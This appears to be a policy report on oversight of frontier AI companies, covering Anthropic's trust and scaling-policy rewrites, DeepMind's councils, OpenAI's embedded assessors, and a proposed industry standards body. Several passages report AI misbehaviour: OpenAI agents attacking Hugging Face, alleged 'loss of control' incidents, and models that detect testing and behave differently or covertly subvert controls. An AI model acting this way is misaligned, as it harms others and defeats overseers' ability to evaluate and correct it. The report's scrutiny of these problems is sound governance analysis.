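### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a failsafe. The required share of stockholders was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful. The trustees could also agree to changes with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors.

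Critics worried that large investors would use the failsafe. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, but according to a statement reproduced in the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, neither owned voting shares, so neither would count towards the supermajority.

Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 moved power towards its seven co-founders. A company they own received a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Other employees received a separate class of shares with votes on a few matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

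If so, the people best placed to override the trust now include the executives it is supposed to watch. They would need employees' support, but OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with Sam Altman in 2023, so such an alliance is realistic. The arrangement also offers protection, because founders who care about safety can block outside investors who don't, and the trust can still choose most of the directors.

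The founders' control can end. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest.

The board has its own safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and neither man works for Anthropic.

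### The responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Under the policy, internal specialists draft a Risk Report, collect criticism from colleagues, and usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

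As an exception, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. This requirement covers the argument most likely to be used to excuse a dangerous release. But it applies only if someone decides that the argument plays "a major role", and the executives who want approval also oversee the report.

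Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it, oversees its budget and receives reports of breaches. Other industries separate these jobs. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A founder has the authority to stop a launch and probably understands the models. But a founder also has a large financial stake in the company, whereas FINRA's staff do not own the brokerage firms they investigate.

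### How staff can report breaches

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it did not uphold. It must not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

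AIWI analysed an earlier version of the reporting rules and noted that they covered only the scaling policy. Anthropic said that it had other, unpublished policies for other misconduct. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and let staff make informal enquiries about a possible breach.

These rules would have helped the Boeing representatives whose worries went no further than their colleagues. The rules' main weakness is that every recipient named in the policy is inside the company or on its board. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly about risks, but the policy does not require it to give the trust the quarterly figures on breaches.

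### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set capability levels, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The company described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

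The promise always had exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause through the footnotes. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed a period in which required safeguards were not yet ready, provided the company acted promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

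Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. It split the policy into modest plans that Anthropic would follow whatever its competitors did, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | Delay the most capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards |
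| Protection against theft of models by hostile states | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can replace an entry-level researcher | A written case that Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Future standards, mostly undefined | Published goals that are not binding |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report covering all models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

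Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the case for asking others to act was weak. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, and the research organisation RAND had called the strictest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped.

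Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. They thought it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn far more attention than admitting high risk in a report. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the new reports. But they came to prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, and they accepted that thresholds with burdensome consequences had given the company a reason not to admit reaching them.

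That defence is fairly persuasive on the pause, but less so on what Anthropic could still have promised. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to getting the board's approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability. Competition does not make either impossible. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

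Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees cannot veto changes. The February announcement did not disclose how the directors voted or what the trustees advised, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected.

### When the company can rewrite the rule

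Anthropic's officer applies rules that Anthropic can change, whereas a university ethics board applies federal rules. As a model approaches a threshold, the company can meet the requirement, break it or amend it. Even perfect enforcement would not stop the company from amending it openly, because that is not a breach. An industry can lobby to weaken an outside rule, but it has to persuade a legislature or agency that also answers to other people.

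The threshold for automated research shows how this can happen. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy removed that threshold. The new threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress, which is about as demanding as the old policy's next level up. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in the effective scale of training, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

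In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The remaining commitments to delay, and the one automatic requirement for an outside review, apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the old threshold did not require one. Its definitions may also have improved, since "double the pace" was ambiguous. But each time, Anthropic itself decided where to set the threshold that would trigger its own obligations.

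By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, loosening some requirements and tightening others. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter safeguards into use, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard had to cover, arguing that they added little to the risks in question. In April 2026 it strengthened its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

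The risk to its reputation did not stop Anthropic from weakening the policy in February, though it may have led the company to explain the change and offer the new reports in return. State law might eventually provide a firmer constraint, since California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks. But Anthropic meets those requirements with a separate document, so its legal duties may not cover everything it promises in the scaling policy.

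### Disclosed breaches and disagreements

Anthropic's fullest public admission of breaches came in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make the model look safer than it was. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic had also replaced some of its tests for autonomous abilities without updating the policy, although the policy's wording arguably required an update.

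Anthropic judged that none of this had put its models' safety at much risk. It began tracking the gaps in its testing, but it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The longer interval may well have allowed better tests, but a regulator does not usually let a firm that has missed a deadline set a later one.

Disagreement inside the company is harder to see, because the policy requires Anthropic to send internal criticism of a Risk Report to the board and the trust, but not to publish it. In October 2025 the company nevertheless published two critiques of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, one by an internal team and one by METR. Both reviewers broadly agreed that the risk was very low, but criticised parts of the argument. Publishing the critiques is a good sign, though openness was easier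 here because the report was a pilot and its conclusion was reassuring.

The full text of a Risk Report also reaches fewer people than it used to. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show it to all staff with regular clearance. Now it must show the full text to at least 200 employees, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal cuts. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Employees who see both the full text and the public version are the most able to notice if the public one is misleading.

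An outside firm must also check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Like the auditors of Responsible Care, the firm does not judge the results of those procedures.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so it has no separate shareholders and no trust to choose its directors. Its paper *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, published in April 2025, describes two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of highly capable future systems and recommends safeguards.

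The councils also have a role in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. In the February 2025 version, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" has accepted a written argument that it is safe. The framework lists the two councils and a Google compliance council as examples of such bodies, so it is unclear which of them decides or what happens if they disagree.

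On paper the councils can refuse a release, but executives hold that power, and Google can change the framework or the councils at any time. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how often the councils have refused or delayed a model. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, calling the release experimental, several weeks before it published a model card, the document that summarises a model's safety tests. It is not publicly known whether either council discussed the model card's delay.

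An earlier body was more open. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outsiders to scrutinise its health business, and the panel published critical annual reports. This openness did not protect the panel from a reorganisation, and it ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the business.

Meta and xAI have disclosed less about who makes such decisions. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework gave the decision to a leadership team, which could ask for more tests, require safeguards or approve a model. The framework did not provide for independent members on that team. xAI planned, in its August 2025 risk management framework, to make named employees responsible for particular risks, and promised that staff could take urgent concerns to the government. It published the framework about three months after its own deadline. Neither company's framework creates a body that could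 overrule the chief executive.

### Proposals for stronger internal bodies

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, divides the design of an internal review body into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. Anthropic has put most effort into legal structure and membership, with a trust whose members do not profit from the company. It has disclosed little about the trust's resources, and most decisions about models stay with two executives. Google DeepMind's councils are close to the work and probably well informed, but they have no known independence from management.

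In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett proposes a team that checks whether a company's risk controls work. It would report to the board and be independent of senior managers, as internal auditors in large companies usually are. It could also receive complaints from staff. Anthropic's policy commits the company to regular internal reviews but does not require the reviewers to be independent of the executives whose work they check.

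An audit team might have noticed the gaps in Anthropic's early tests, or found that OpenAI's monitoring software was not running before the Hugging Face attack. It would have helped little with Anthropic's February rewrite, because auditors check whether a company follows its rules, and Anthropic changed its rules openly. Auditors could still have told the directors how close the models were to the old thresholds, so the decision would have been better informed.

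Fan and Nguyen go further and propose that the law require boards to have a safety committee. Anthropic already has one, and so does OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, so the requirement would most affect companies that leave safety decisions to management. It would also stop companies from abolishing a committee that became inconvenient.

Boeing's experience suggests that a committee alone may not achieve much. Its board set up a permanent safety committee in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, but that did not prevent the panel blowout of January 2024. A law requiring a safety committee would do more if it also gave the committee its own auditors and a say over any change to the company's safety policy. Anthropic's safety committee would then have had to hold a recorded vote before the company dropped its promise to pause.

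## Outside assessors and auditors of AI developers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

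### Why developers bring in outsiders

The internal safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their information from the companies' own staff. An outside assessor can test a model or a safeguard without answering to the managers who want to launch it. OpenAI has used outside testers since the launch of GPT-4, partly to guard against confirming its own assumptions, according to its November 2025 post *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

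Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do serious damage while only the company is using it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether the company monitors every use of it or how staff respond to warnings, and the danger depends on both. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently.

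Outside assessors have sometimes had little time to do their work. In the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

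### How an assessor can depend on the developer

An assessor needs the developer's permission to see anything that is not public, and often to publish what it finds. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. It also said that it had the final say on what went into its system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

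Other developers have had similar control over what assessors disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose before it wrote the public report. Readers cannot check whether companies use this power only to protect trade secrets.

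Payment is a more familiar problem, but an assessor that refuses it still depends on developers for access. Few companies have frontier models, and a research group needs an invitation from one of them to study unreleased models. A group that embarrasses the company may not be invited back. Sponsors of drug trials have similar power over the commercial ethics boards they choose. But an assessor that overlooked a serious danger to keep its access could lose its reputation, which is the main reason anyone reads its reports.

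### What OpenAI agreed in November

The four assessors have different tasks and terms, but all will study alignment, which means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
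| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds |

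Apollo Research has made the largest commitment whose size is public. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six people would work within OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, or roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have done so while OpenAI's staff were using them, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

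OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims and to particular models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security, or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it might be unfavourable. The promise is useful, but an outsider would struggle to prove a breach because the most damaging records may also contain genuine secrets.

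METR's first assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can design experiments to draw out bad behaviour. In October, it had proposed a broader assessment that included analysing internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

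Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to run a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

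Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will use its own software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI fix faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that helps debug a training run would later be partly judging its own work. This is one reason Congress barred financial auditors from selling many other services to their clients.

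### Talking to staff and publishing the results

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR published by Boise State Public Radio.

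Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo has access to the system's logs and they confirm the claim, it can report it. If the logs are outside its agreed access, it must ask OpenAI to confirm. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot report the engineer's claim.

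This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. The drawback is that employees are most useful to an investigator when they know something the documents do not record. An employee who wanted to raise a concern would also have to accept that OpenAI might learn of the conversation. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, at least two of them in disputes over their contacts with outside groups.

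OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. Both can explain how the redactions affect their conclusions, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This lets readers treat a conclusion with more caution, but they still cannot examine the missing evidence.

The restriction on internal models is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found that one was as dangerous as the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it could not tell the public.

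Transluce could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. It can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee will now have some evidence from people whom OpenAI cannot dismiss or deny a pay rise, although OpenAI still decides what those people can see.

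### The dispute over Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow access and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She found it absurd to liken the assessors to employees when none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work, and they could talk about company matters only with approved colleagues.

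Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones complains that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine has a reason to be unsympathetic, since its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support most of the complaint.

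The three dismissed researchers also thought OpenAI was retreating from the promise. Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Both men are in dispute with the company, but they had seen the negotiations or worked with the evaluators.

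In reply, OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations do not yet have standards and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

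OpenAI had proposals to work from, although the industry has not settled on a standard. METR had published one, and the AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum operating conditions for evaluators, which Transluce will use to document its own terms. Companies have good reasons for some limits, because an outsider with an employee's access could leak a model or expose weaknesses in its security. That risk justifies screening assessors and supervising how they handle sensitive files, but it does not easily explain why METR should study one training run instead of several.

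A later report suggests that the access may have narrowed in practice. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so the claim needs confirmation, perhaps from Apollo's own reports.

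None of this suggests that the assessors have been captured. Transluce said publicly that its access fell short, and Apollo secured the right to publicise the limits on its work. A body anxious to please OpenAI would probably have done neither. The more immediate risk is that careful assessors will examine too little and find no problems, and that people will take their reports as a verdict on the whole company.

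### What Anthropic has in place

Anthropic was the first to pledge employee-level access. Its Responsible Scaling Policy already provided for a yearly outside check of procedures and for reviews of Risk Reports by outside reviewers whom its trust approves.

The trust's say over reviewers is better than OpenAI's arrangement in one respect, because Anthropic's executives cannot choose a reviewer whom the trustees reject. OpenAI's committee receives Transluce's findings, but OpenAI selected the four assessors. An evaluator with an employee's access, who could discover risks that Anthropic had left out of its reports, would add far more than either of the company's reviews.

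### The White House Accord and state law

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a different promise from Altman's. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

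The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that signed it can choose and pay its own auditor and agree on a narrow scope. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the November agreements satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. If the accord becomes the accepted measure of success, a company could meet it with far less than employee-level access.

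States can impose duties that a company cannot abandon at will. Illinois has turned to an audit law, and California to a register of AI auditors. Whether such measures make auditors more independent depends on who selects and pays them. If the developer does both, a legal duty requires an audit, but the auditor still has an incentive to keep the developer as a client. A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but a developer could still look for the most lenient auditor on it.

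In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation has not been tested in court. If it is even partly right, an assessment confined to one training run will miss most of what went wrong. A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that its assessors can only request.

### Levels of assurance

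Before any of these promises were made, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a fuller scheme for outside audits, in which auditors would examine a developer's whole organisation and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Six of the 48 listed authors are from Apollo, METR and Transluce. These organisations would benefit from more demand for audits, but their staff also know what evaluators need to see.

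The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
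- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

OpenAI is a leading developer, so level 2 is the relevant target. The November agreements partly meet its access requirement, because assessors can study unreleased models, raw reasoning and training records. They fall short on the other two requirements because OpenAI chooses much of the evidence and each assessor has a narrow task. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main function.

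The assessments also cover only some of the risks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. The November work is almost entirely about unintended behaviour. That was a sensible place to start after the summer's incidents, but even if all four assessors reported favourably, readers would learn little about whether a foreign government could steal OpenAI's models.

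An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that findings expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also recommend regular deep assessments, automatic monitoring in between, and extra reviews after a major release or incident. The six-week pilot at OpenAI could not provide this, but the planned second pilot would be a step towards it.

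The proposal would protect auditors' independence through disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce has avoided the payment problem in its own pilot by accepting no payment. This arrangement may not last if audits become routine, because somebody would have to fund large teams every year.

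The agreements' main weakness is their lack of standard terms. OpenAI negotiated separately with each assessor, so an assessor that insisted on full employee access could have lost its place to one that accepted less. Common minimum terms would remove the pressure to accept weaker ones only if assessors refused to work below the minimum or the law required it.

Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that replaced peer review among American accounting firms. The government would have final approval of the new body's standards. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an assessor that was lenient with one developer would risk losing the right to audit any developer.

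## The self-regulatory body proposed for frontier AI

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its outside assessors, since no industry body sets common ones. By September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body that would write standards for testing models and decide which auditors are qualified. The idea began in July as a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) under federal oversight, like FINRA, but the version the companies were preparing in September had no government overseer.

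### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He suggested that the United States set up a standards body with independent technical experts and open-source developers on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

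The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Less capable models would be exempt. At first, developers would submit frontier models voluntarily, and the body would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether they deceived people or evaded safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

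Hassabis wrote that developers would share a model "up to 30 days before release". Kahn's article on the proposal, *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), gave the period as at least 30 days, which would be much stricter. Under Hassabis's wording, a developer could submit a model three days before launch, too late for thorough testing.

Developers would also help write the first tests. That is probably unavoidable because few other people know the models well, but a developer that knows a test can train its model to pass it. Hassabis therefore wanted the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret. He also wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

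Demis Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

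### The administration's plan

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the version in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI developers and Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, would help set its standards.

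The developers had a commercial reason to want such a regulator. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies thought these demands excessive, and a standing body with published tests would at least be more predictable.

The SEC seems an odd choice to oversee AI safety. Kahn explains the choice by saying the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and supervise them. This overstates the point, because Congress has created similar arrangements for futures trading and the electricity grid. The SEC's authority also covers securities firms, not AI developers, so it would probably have needed a new law to supervise the AI body as it supervises FINRA.

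The plan stalled before anyone had settled such questions. A draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

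### The three companies continue alone

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

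Most of the public detail comes from that report, which relied on unnamed sources. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李, adds that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep safety promises they have already made, which could be useful because Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" for assessors led to an argument about what the phrase meant.

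The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to the government and outside assessors. They did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Some people on the list had not been contacted and may no longer have been under consideration.

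Both would bring expertise that few others have, but each would also have a conflict of interest. SAFA might have to accredit METR, which Barnes runs, or judge whether OpenAI had reported an incident properly. Recusal could deal with individual cases, but if the same few experts advise the developers, the assessors and the standards body, SAFA could often lose their advice when it most needs it.

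As of December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signers of the White House Accord, including all three founders, had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They will therefore probably choose their first auditors before SAFA can accredit any.

| Design question | Hassabis, July 2026 | Administration, July 2026 | Three companies, September 2026 |
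|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it? | Independent experts and open-source developers among others; shares of seats undecided | Undecided | Undecided; several candidates for senior posts |
| Who pays for it? | Mostly industry | Undecided | Not disclosed |
| What can it see? | Models that developers submit, voluntarily at first | Undecided | Incident reports; its own testing undecided |
| What can it impose? | Nothing at first; later it could keep a model off the US market | Undecided | Auditor accreditation; enforcement powers not set out |
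| What does it publish? | Not specified | Undecided | Not disclosed |
| Who can overrule or replace it? | A federal overseer, not named | The SEC, in a role still undecided | No public authority |

A public authority could still pressure SAFA informally, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with INPO's members. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Unlike the nuclear regulator, it also has no power to shut anything down.

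### What the law gives FINRA

Federal law makes FINRA membership compulsory and puts FINRA under the SEC's supervision. Andrew Tuch, a law professor quoted by the Moroccan news site Le360, stresses that every text governing FINRA either came from Congress or was produced under SEC supervision.

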